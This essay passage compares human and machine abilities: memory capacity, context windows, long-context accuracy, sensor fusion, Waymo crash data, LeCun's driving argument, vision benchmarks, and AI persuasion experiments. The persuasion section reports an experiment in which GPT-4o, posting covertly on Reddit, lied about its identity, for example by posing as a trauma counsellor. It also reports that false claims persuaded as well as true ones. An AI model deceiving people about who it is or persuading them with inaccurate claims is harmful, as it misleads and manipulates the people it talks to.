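Both methods tried to isolate what had come from the material itself. Landauer subtracted what people could guess, and Morris and colleagues used strings that could not be guessed. But the models trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings in each, so a model learning a set of a million strings saw each one about 2,000 times, while Landauer's participants studied their material for a short time. The figure for models is therefore the most they can store after intensive drill, whereas Landauer's is how much people retain from ordinary experience. Landauer made the same distinction in the title of a later article,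 *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). His estimate also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, as Merkle points out.

Merkle cites estimates that the human brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At one bit per synapse, this hardware would hold between 1.25 and 125 terabytes, so even the lowest estimate is more than the model holds. Merkle distrusts such figures because the brain is highly redundant and not every synapse necessarily adds to memory. Landauer speculated that the redundancy is useful, and that people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because they have far more hardware than their stored knowledge requires.

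The 450-gigabyte estimate is itself uncertain. It is for a model with a trillion parameters, 50,000 times as many as the largest model in the random-string experiment had. Morris and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on text, but used them to check how well one can tell whether a passage was in the training data, which tests capacity only indirectly. Other experiments give fewer bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 bits with an estimate of about 2 bits, which came from training models on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels instead of random strings and found 0.78 bits.

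At 0.78 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would store about 98 gigabytes, still nearly 800 times Landauer's figure. So it is fairly safe to conclude that a large model can retain far more arbitrary detail than a person has been shown to retain. But its capacity is still limited. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and a hundred passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia.

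### Four chunks and a million tokens

People use working memory to hold a few things in mind while doing something with them. In the 1950s the psychologist George Miller suggested a limit of about seven items. Nelson Cowan later lowered this to about four chunks, or meaningful groups. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks for somebody who recognises the groups.

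The limit depends on the material. According to the same article, people can repeat about eight digits or nearly six concrete words, but retain only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. Silent repetition accounts for part of this. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that people recall about three chunks when experimenters prevent it. Psychologists still disagree about what to count, which is the subject of *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*.

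GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. Up to 922,000 of them can be input, according to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*. That much input is about 690,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

A context window is more like a book lying open on a desk than like human working memory. All the text stays available, but the reader still has to find the right page and keep track of the plot, which people need working memory to do. It would therefore be wrong to divide a million tokens by four items and call the model's working memory 250,000 times larger. A better comparison would measure what a model can do with a long text in its window.

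### Longer inputs, lower accuracy

Language models generally perform worse as their input gets longer. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found this in 18 models, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a database for feeding models short, selected passages, so it benefits from the finding, but researchers without this commercial interest have found much the same.

A language model can do worse on a long input even when it can find the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by putting irrelevant essays between the facts of a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, a small Llama model could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 per cent lower than with short inputs. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank spaces.

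The effect varied a lot between models. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost only one percentage point on these problems, while Claude 3.5 fell 67.6 points to about 15 per cent. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so Claude 3.5 had probably stopped giving usable answers, which is a different problem from poor reasoning. All these models are now old.

Newer models do better, but some still lose much more than others on long inputs. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged each of 26 models' results over a range of input lengths, first up to 128,000 tokens and then up to a million. Including the longer inputs lowered the overall score by 24.3 per cent on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5 per cent, while one version of GLM-4.7 lost 60.5 per cent. Some of the decline occurred simply because the test program cut out the middle of any input that was too long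 for a model's window.

The losses also varied widely between abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained almost perfect at learning a classification from examples, scoring 98, but its score for finding several linked items in a long text fell from 85 to 50. The position of information in the text also matters, even at much shorter lengths. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the input, which was at most about 16,000 tokens long.

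### Keeping track of the cups

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what people use working memory for. It separates recall of an answer stated in the text from two abilities needed when the text doesn't state the answer. One is state tracking. In the simplest example, the text lists a series of swaps between balls hidden under cups, and the model has to say where the balls end up. Each step is easy, but one missed swap can make the final answer wrong. A model that got 99.9 per cent of swaps right would complete 1,000 without a mistake 37 per cent of the time, and 5,000 less than 1 per cent of the time.

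The other is pattern learning, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a long record of that player's games.

Yen and colleagues tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. With inputs of 512,000 tokens, the leading commercial models recalled information almost perfectly. On the cups task and two similar ones, many of them did no better than simple baselines such as guessing. Across all the models, scores on the two harder abilities fell by up to 80 per cent as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also did well on the easier versions of long tasks but failed badly as the tasks got harder.

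The cup result makes the models look worse than they would be in practice, where an agent with a code interpreter could solve the game with a few lines of code. Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, because many real tasks are too loosely structured for it. Some models also used up their token limit for written reasoning while going through the swaps one at a time, but raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens did not help.

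Yen and colleagues write that a person with enough time could solve all the state-tracking tasks perfectly. This seems right for a patient person with pencil and paper. Without paper, someone who can hold four chunks in working memory would soon lose track of dozens of tables of cups. People are good at replacing old information with new. They remember where the ball is now and forget where it was before, whereas every old swap stays in a model's context window alongside the new ones.

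### Learning from a day's work

A new office assistant who learns on Monday that a client wants invoices in euros will do it on Tuesday without being told, and by the end of the month she will have a fair idea of the client's other preferences. A language model can follow the same instruction while it is in the context window, but the next conversation starts from the same fixed parameters. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

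GPT-6 Astra's training data ends on 30 April 2026, so its parameters contain nothing about the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It can discuss the proof if someone supplies the text or lets it search the web, but it has to read about the proof again in every new conversation.

A model can keep everything in its window only for a while. Someone who talks for eight hours at 150 words a minute produces 72,000 words, or 96,000 tokens, and would fill Astra's input limit in less than two working weeks. The results on pattern learning suggest that the model would stop getting better at predicting what the person will do well before then, even with more examples to learn from. In the tests by Yen and colleagues, some models improved at first as the record got longer, but most failed to use the additional examples, and scores eventually fell.

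### Notes, retrieval and new parameters

The simplest remedy is to write things down. When an agent's context window fills up, the harness can have the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. Each summary leaves something out, however. If nine in ten of the details that matter later survive each round, only 59 per cent are left after five rounds. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a different method for its programming agent Codex. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, this method preserves the earlier context and retrieves parts of it when needed. The company's description is not enough to judge how much this helps.

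Du and colleagues tested a minimal form of note-taking, in which GPT-4o copied out the relevant facts from a long input and then answered from the copy alone. Its scores, already high, rose by up to 4 per cent. This modest gain required no new training.

In retrieval, the harness keeps the documents outside the context window, searches them, and inserts only the passages that seem relevant, so a task with a million-token archive may not need a million-token context. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes the length of a task's material from the length of what the model takes in at once.

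There is good evidence that shorter inputs help. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents. When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy. A retrieval system that cut the input back to 32,000 tokens might recover most of that loss, provided it never discarded the passage with the answer. But it would do little for the cup game, where leaving out any line gives the wrong result, or for identifying a client's habits that only show up across hundreds of invoices.

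The remedy closest to human learning is to change the parameters. Full retraining is expensive, so developers often leave the original parameters alone and train a small set of additional ones, called a LoRA adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of such adapters with random sequences. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter stored about 2 bits per added parameter and may have had room for more. On several smaller models, the measured amount was zero for the largest set of sequences, even though the adapters had learned something. A model trained on real text initially needs more bits to encode random tokens than a model that treats all tokens as equally likely. The adapters' limited training went into correcting this, and the measure did not count that improvement.

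Space does not seem to be the main obstacle. At two bits per parameter, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 20 million bits. A person who learns at Landauer's two bits per second takes in 57,600 bits in an eight-hour day, so the adapter could hold what that person learns in almost 350 working days.

The harder problem is getting the right information into an adapter. The adapters went through up to 16,000 training steps on a fixed set of data, while the assistant needed to learn about the euros from a single mention. Somebody or something also has to decide which of the day's events are worth keeping, and which were mistakes or attempts to mislead the model. Training on new material also tends to damage what a network has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A reliable solution to these problems would be very valuable, because a developer could copy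 whatever one system had learned to all the others. But measurements of adapter capacity give little indication of how close anyone is to finding one.

### Forgetting and making things up

People lose most details quickly. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, then relearned them after delays ranging from 20 minutes to 31 days (covered in Crump Lab's *Memory I*, 2021). He reported that relearning took 58 per cent less time than the original learning after 20 minutes, and 21 per cent less after 31 days. Most of the loss came early, and what was left after a day or two faded slowly.

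A model has no such curve. Text in its context window does not fade with time, and its parameters are the same a year later. It can recall the window exactly over distances no person could manage, as the small Llama model did with the 970 problems it recited.

Morris and colleagues tested how well their language models recalled training data by giving them the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checking whether they continued it word for word. With very small training sets, the models always did. As the sets grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the models had never seen. So when these models reproduced a passage from a large training set, it was usually because the continuation was predictable. The results could differ for passages that occur many times in the training data, which is why Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates.

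People also reconstruct a lot of what they remember. Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* gives the example of being asked to recall everything you did two days ago. Most people go through the day in their minds, and they can easily fill a gap with what usually happens. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". In their first experiment, people recalled the word "sleep" about 40 per cent of the time, though it was not on the list. The same year, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell got about a quarter of their 24 participants to remember, at least in part, getting lost in a shopping mall as children, though this had never happened.

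Models also invent things, even when given the source. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* includes questions about people or things that do not appear in the documents, which a model should point out. Llama 3.3 70B instead made up an answer 42 per cent of the time with 32,000 tokens of documents and 54 per cent with 128,000. GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3 to 12 per cent. The large gap between them suggests that training can prevent much of this.

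The tests are too different for these percentages to rank models against people. Both make the mistake of filling gaps with something plausible, but the models did so with the documents in their context windows the whole time. Roediger and McDermott's participants had to recall the list from memory, and most people would have avoided the mistake with the words written in front of them.

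## Several senses at once: driverless cars and human drivers

A driver has to act on sight, sound and the feel of the car together, in traffic that keeps changing, whereas text stays the same while a person or a model works on it. The performance of people and machines at driving is also unusually well documented, because driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public streets.

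### How people combine sight and touch

Suppose someone wants to know how wide a box is. By sight she would say 30 cm, and by touch 35 cm. She could trust the better sense and ignore the other, or take the simple average. If the errors of the two senses are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, a weighted average is more accurate than either:

combined estimate = w₁ · sight + w₂ · touch

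w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), and w₂ = 1 − w₁

σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors (standard deviations) of sight and touch, and their squares are the variances. Each sense's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance. If sight is typically wrong by 2 cm and touch by 4 cm, the inverses are 1/4 and 1/16, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a combined estimate of 31 cm. The variance of that estimate is 1 / (1/4 + 1/16) = 3.2, so its typical error is about 1.8 cm, slightly smaller than that of sight alone. If dim light raised the error of sight to 8 cm, the weights would swap and the estimate would move to 34 cm.

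People do something very similar without calculating. *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction* describes a 2002 experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks that showed this. Participants judged the size of objects that they could both see and feel, while the experimenters added noise to what they saw. The more noise there was, the more the participants relied on touch. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* points out that this is not trivial, because the reliability of each sense changes from moment to moment. It found that people even adjust how much they rely on each sense when they feel an object through a tool that makes touch more or less sensitive.

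The rule also applies within a single sense. In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) had people hold a disk edge-on between thumb and index finger. People could judge its size from the distance between their fingers and from the dent in their finger pads, since a smaller disk has a more sharply curved edge. They combined the two cues instead of relying on the better one alone.

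The formula is only an approximation, though. In *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*, Kirsch and Kunde (2019) had people enclose on-screen objects with cursors they moved by hand. The results shifted in the predicted direction, but the amounts differed systematically from the predictions. The senses can also help each other in ways that averaging doesn't describe. *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* cites an experiment in which people recognised vibrations faster when they could see their hand.

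### Cameras, radar and lasers

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, equips its cars with cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. Radar does the same with radio waves, and it also measures speed directly, because the echo from an approaching object has a higher frequency. Human drivers have neither lidar nor radar, so they have to infer distance and speed from what they see, and they can look in only one direction at a time.

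Engineers can combine these signals with the same formula. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cyclist is about 40 metres ahead, and that the camera's estimate of the distance is typically off by 2 metres, the radar's by 0.5 and the lidar's by 0.1. The lidar then gets a weight of 0.96, the radar 0.04 and the camera almost nothing. If dense fog raises the camera's error to 10 metres and the lidar's to 5, the radar's weight rises to 0.99. The camera is still essential for other tasks, such as recognising the colour of a traffic light.

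The previous estimate is another cue. If the cyclist was 40 metres away a tenth of a second ago, and the gap was closing at 10 metres a second, she should now be 39 metres away. The Kalman filter, which engineers have used since the 1960s, weights this prediction against the new measurements by the same rule. Neural networks now do much of the combining, so the weights may not appear as explicit numbers. But a network trained to reduce its errors will tend to rely on the more accurate signal.

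More sensors don't always help. Heavy rain can affect the camera and the lidar at once, which means their errors are no longer independent. The car also has to work out which signals belong to the same object, because averaging the position of a cyclist with that of a parked van would give the wrong position for both.

### Fewer crashes per mile

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver by January 2025. The biggest improvement was at intersections, where the cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than human drivers would have had. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the company supplied the mileage.

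Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. At intersections, Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. Waymo says its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, or 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes instead of 58.

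The figure for human drivers is partly an estimate, because they do not report every crash to the police. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo applies a 32 per cent correction for this to injury crashes. The correction is reasonable, but without it the reduction would still be about three quarters.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers looked for crashes comparable to those human drivers have that are reported to the police. Removing duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads left 736 crashes, involving several companies' cars.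 The researchers read the reports and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in 159 of them, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. They compared these 64, over about 50 million miles, with some 900,000 police-reported crash involvements of human drivers over 222 billion miles. The table gives part of the result.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's rate divided by people's (95% interval) |
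|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hitting a car from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| With non-fatal injuries | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

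Overall, Waymo cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers. Their advantage was greatest in the crashes a driver has most control over, such as running into the car in front. The difference in how often they were hit from behind, which depends largely on the other driver, could be due to chance. The cyclist figure is based on only three crashes, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from much lower than human drivers' to much higher.

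Waymo calculates injury rates more than twice as high as the IIHS does, both for its own cars and for human drivers. Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human figures, while the IIHS removes minor crashes from the Waymo figures. Yet both analyses give Waymo's cars almost the same reduction in injury rate compared with human drivers, 82 and 81 per cent, so it is unlikely that either method created the advantage. The IIHS analysis is not a fully independent check, because it also had to use Waymo's mileage, and the companies write the crash reports themselves.

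Waymo's advantage varied by city. Teoh and colleagues found that its crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco comparison may be unfair to Waymo, because its cars stayed mostly in the city while the human figures included Oakland and other surrounding areas. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than human drivers', but that figure was based on two crashes.

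### The average driver as a baseline

These studies compare Waymo with people as they actually drive, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues state that this comparison does not measure how well a person could drive. A car that does better than the average driver could still do worse than a careful, sober 45-year-old, and no study on this scale has ruled that out.

Some critics, cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with a national fleet that includes old ones mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the headline figure, but Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues had already tested it in a 2024 study that Waymo published. They compared insurance claims against Waymo with claims against the latest human-driven models, and still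 found about 90 per cent fewer injury claims. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks aggregate figures can serve as public relations and distract from rare failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Infobae reports that Waymo told the federal government of 797 crashes in six months. But most crashes of Waymo's cars are very minor. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in 43 per cent of all crashes of its cars, the impact changed the car's speed by less than one mile an hour.

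Waymo's injury figures are also lower because its cars often have nobody inside to be hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California. In the IIHS sample, 81 per cent of crashes with an empty Waymo car caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when someone was on board. The overall crash rate avoids most of this problem, so its figure of 68 per cent is a better guide to how well the cars drive than the injury figures of 81 and 82 per cent.

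Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo cars have fewer of them than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in one about every 45 million miles. Waymo cars had none in 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of going that far without one. In September 2025, after the period studied, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died when another car hit him.

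All of these figures are for ordinary streets in a few American cities. Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 because its cars had trouble with construction sites. The figures also don't show how safe other companies' cars are, because Waymo is the only company that publishes full mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, and its results agree with those of Kusano and colleagues. But a company's cars could crash far too often and still have an ordinary mix of crash types.

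### A teenager's 20 hours

LeCun's complaint in his reply to Musk of 22 November was about "level-5" driving, so Waymo's record doesn't contradict it. Waymo's cars are level 4 on the car industry's scale, which means they drive without supervision under certain conditions, such as within a mapped city. A level 5 car could drive under all conditions, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) confirms that none exists.

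One user quoted by NDTV replied that the label is irrelevant, because superhuman driverless cars are already carrying paying customers. The user is largely right about safety in Waymo's service areas, but LeCun was talking about the range of places a driver can handle. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in Norway and manage, whereas Waymo first sends cars with human drivers to map a new city.

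LeCun also objected to the amount of data, contrasting a teenager's 20 hours of practice with the "billions of hours" available to Musk, whose company Tesla collects recordings from its customers' cars. Another user replied that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". LeCun's own arithmetic supports this reply. According to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes of visual data a second, or roughly 100 terabytes. A large language model trains on about 60 terabytes of text. By the same method, a 17-year-old who is awake 16 hours a day has had about 99,000 hours of visual experience, 5,000 times her driving practice. She already knows that cars are solid and that children run after balls, so she can spend the 20 hours learning to use the pedals and judge gaps in traffic.

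But this reply only narrows the gap. A billion hours is 50 million times as long as the teenager's driving practice and about 10,000 times as long as her whole waking life. Some of the remaining difference may come from evolution, which gave her eyes and a brain suited to moving about. Much of the recorded driving is also repetitive, and an hour on an empty motorway adds little. Even so, people seem to learn much more from each hour of experience than current machines do.

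It is less clear how much this matters. Twenty hours of practice do not make a good driver, and teenagers who have just passed their test crash far more often than older people. A million teenagers need 20 million hours of practice, while a company can copy a trained driving program to its whole fleet overnight. If the task stays the same, the program has to learn it only once. Slow learning is a much greater handicap where the task keeps changing or nobody has recorded enough examples.

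LeCun has used the driving argument for years. In 2024 he said an AI system smarter than people could learn to drive in under a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*. But in 2022 he told ZDNET, in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, that level 5 cars were entirely possible without common sense, though only with an enormous amount of engineering. If so, building such a car would not show that machines had become generally intelligent. The lack of one is still good evidence against Musk, because a superintelligence should be able to drive anywhere people can.

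Like Musk, LeCun has a commercial interest in the question. He left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", systems that learn from cameras and other sensors to predict the consequences of actions (Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026)). His company is worth more if investors believe that language models lack something essential.

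### Pictures that a child can read

The programs that drive cars are specialised, so tests of vision are a more direct way to examine LeCun's claim about language models. A model that accepts pictures usually divides each one into small squares and converts every square into a list of numbers, which it processes together with the text. Sound is converted in a similar way. Video often reaches the model as still frames, perhaps one per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 14 metres between frames.

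*BabyVision* (2026) tests abilities that children have before they can explain them. Babies understand by three or four months that a hidden object still exists, and young children can trace a path or complete a pattern. The benchmark's tasks therefore need little language and no expert knowledge. In one kind, the model has to follow a single line through a tangle to find where it ends. A child can run a finger along the line, but a model that first turns the picture into something like a description has trouble, because it is hard to say in words which of two crossing lines is which.

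Adults averaged 94.1 per cent on *BabyVision*. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent, below the level of six-year-olds, although it could answer questions about medical images and physics diagrams. The model is now a year old, and newer ones may do considerably better. The answer format may also have lowered its score. A model might identify the right path but fail to put it into words, so the researchers built a second version in which models answer by drawing.

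In 2025, *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 six points out of ten for auditory abilities and four for visual ones. That model is also old, so neither result shows what the best systems of late 2026 can do, but both fit LeCun's view that a system can be far better at language than at understanding what it sees.

### Hands

LeCun also claimed in his post that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do with no prior training. None of the replies NDTV quotes disputed this.

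Touch is much of the reason. The skin of one human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which detect when a wet glass begins to slip. The grip then tightens within about a tenth of a second, before the person decides to tighten it. Cameras are a poor substitute because the fingers hide the places where they touch the glass. A robot with accurate joints could measure the distance between its fingers in Allen and Goldreich's experiment, but without sensitive skin it would have no second cue to combine with that measurement.

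Training data for robots is also scarce. The internet holds billions of pictures and videos, but these show how people move and almost never how hard they press. Developers have to collect much of the data themselves, for instance by having people steer robots through a task by remote control. Homes are also less orderly than streets. Waymo can map a city once and update the map, but a household robot has to work in a kitchen where people often move things.

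Household robotics has no widely accepted measure like crashes per million miles, so it is hard to say how far behind robots are. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning entry scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Robots have probably improved since then, but simulated kitchens are easier than real ones in some respects, since dropping a glass in simulation does no real damage.

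## Communication: persuading people and exchanging information between machines

Machines can exchange information in several ways that people can't, such as by copying a driving program to a whole fleet. But they mostly have to use words to communicate with people. Persuasion is a good test of how well they do this, because researchers can ask people their opinions before and after a conversation.

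### Chatbots against debate champions

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on a British policy issue, discussed it in a chat, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

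AI persuaders moved opinions about 13 points further than the control conversations did. The table gives the same measure for four groups of people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
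| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and only about the best tenth faced AI. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best could win £1,000.

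Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that group averages were hiding a few people more persuasive than AI. They estimated each person's effect separately, using a method that pulls extreme results towards the group average, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after chatting with either Claude or a canvasser whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to Claude gave 21 pence more and people who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

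### Thirty-seven claims in one conversation

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. As a result, the AI fitted about 37 checkable claims into a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is the main reason it won.

They tested the idea by limiting AI to the debaters' pace and length, which cut its claims to about 12 per conversation. It faced 43 of the debaters, who had returned for eight hours of coaching. These debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have written in their place. The slowed-down AI and the coached debaters did equally well. AI at full speed still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 before the coaching.

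Slowing AI down also made its messages shorter, so the test can't separate the effect of the number of claims from the effects of speed and length. But there is other evidence that facts matter. In earlier experiments, chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and how strongly participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much was false. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, so few people could have inspected most of them.

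The chat format also put the human experts at a disadvantage. Debaters and canvassers normally speak, but here they had to type. Writing 54 words in 95 seconds is 34 words a minute, including the time to read and think. At a comfortable speaking rate of 160 words a minute, they could have said about 250 words in that time, nearly as many as AI wrote. The chat also prevented them from pasting in prepared answers or typing while waiting for a reply. The experiments are strong evidence that AI is better at persuading strangers by text, but a spoken debate could turn out differently.

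### Ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy issues, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

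Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that such results carry over to the outside world, noting that the donations were fractions of a pound. He puts AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, mainly because he sees so little effect of AI persuasion in real life. But he also counts building relationships, creating ideologies and influencing the public as persuasion, and AI could be mediocre at these while still out-persuading professionals in a 14-minute chat.

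Laboratory rules can also make AI look weaker than it is, because no ethics committee would knowingly let a laboratory study measure how much it helps an AI to lie about who it is. Linch cites an experiment in which Zurich researchers secretly let GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. It seems to have done better than about 98 per cent of users, compared with 78 per cent in a test by OpenAI that only rated written arguments. On Reddit it also lied about its identity, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor.

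The human persuaders in all four experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI may not be more persuasive than a friend or family doctor, whom people trust more than a stranger.

### How much information people transmit

The debaters may have lost because they couldn't produce words fast enough. To measure how fast people convey information in speech, the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019, using recordings of native speakers reading short texts aloud. They multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, which depends on how hard it is to predict from the syllable before. A syllable with a one-in-64 chance of following the previous one carries 6 bits.

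Languages with simple syllables were spoken faster. A speaker who says eight syllables a second at 5 bits each transmits 40 bits a second, the same as one who says five syllables a second at 8 bits each. The average across all the languages studied was about 39 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, arrive at a lower figure of about 10 bits a second for human behaviour in general. One of their examples is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute:

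2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that a person's information rate is how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task they remove each second. In typed English, each character carries only about 1 bit, because readers can often guess the next letter. The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits the keys, since this doesn't change the text.

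Zheng and Meister use the same method to estimate that people take in 13 bits a second when listening to English, a third of Coupé's figure for speech. Most of the difference comes from how much context each estimate includes. Coupé's team predicted each syllable only from the one before it, but a listener can also use the rest of the sentence and the topic, so each syllable adds less new information.

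Markus Meister argued in an interview with The Transmitter that slow fingers don't set the limit, because perception alone runs at about the same rate. For instance, a champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. A cube has about 2 to the 65th power possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or about 12 bits a second. The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough order of magnitude, and some activities are faster. The same list of measurements gives 30 to 50 bits a second for recognising objects.

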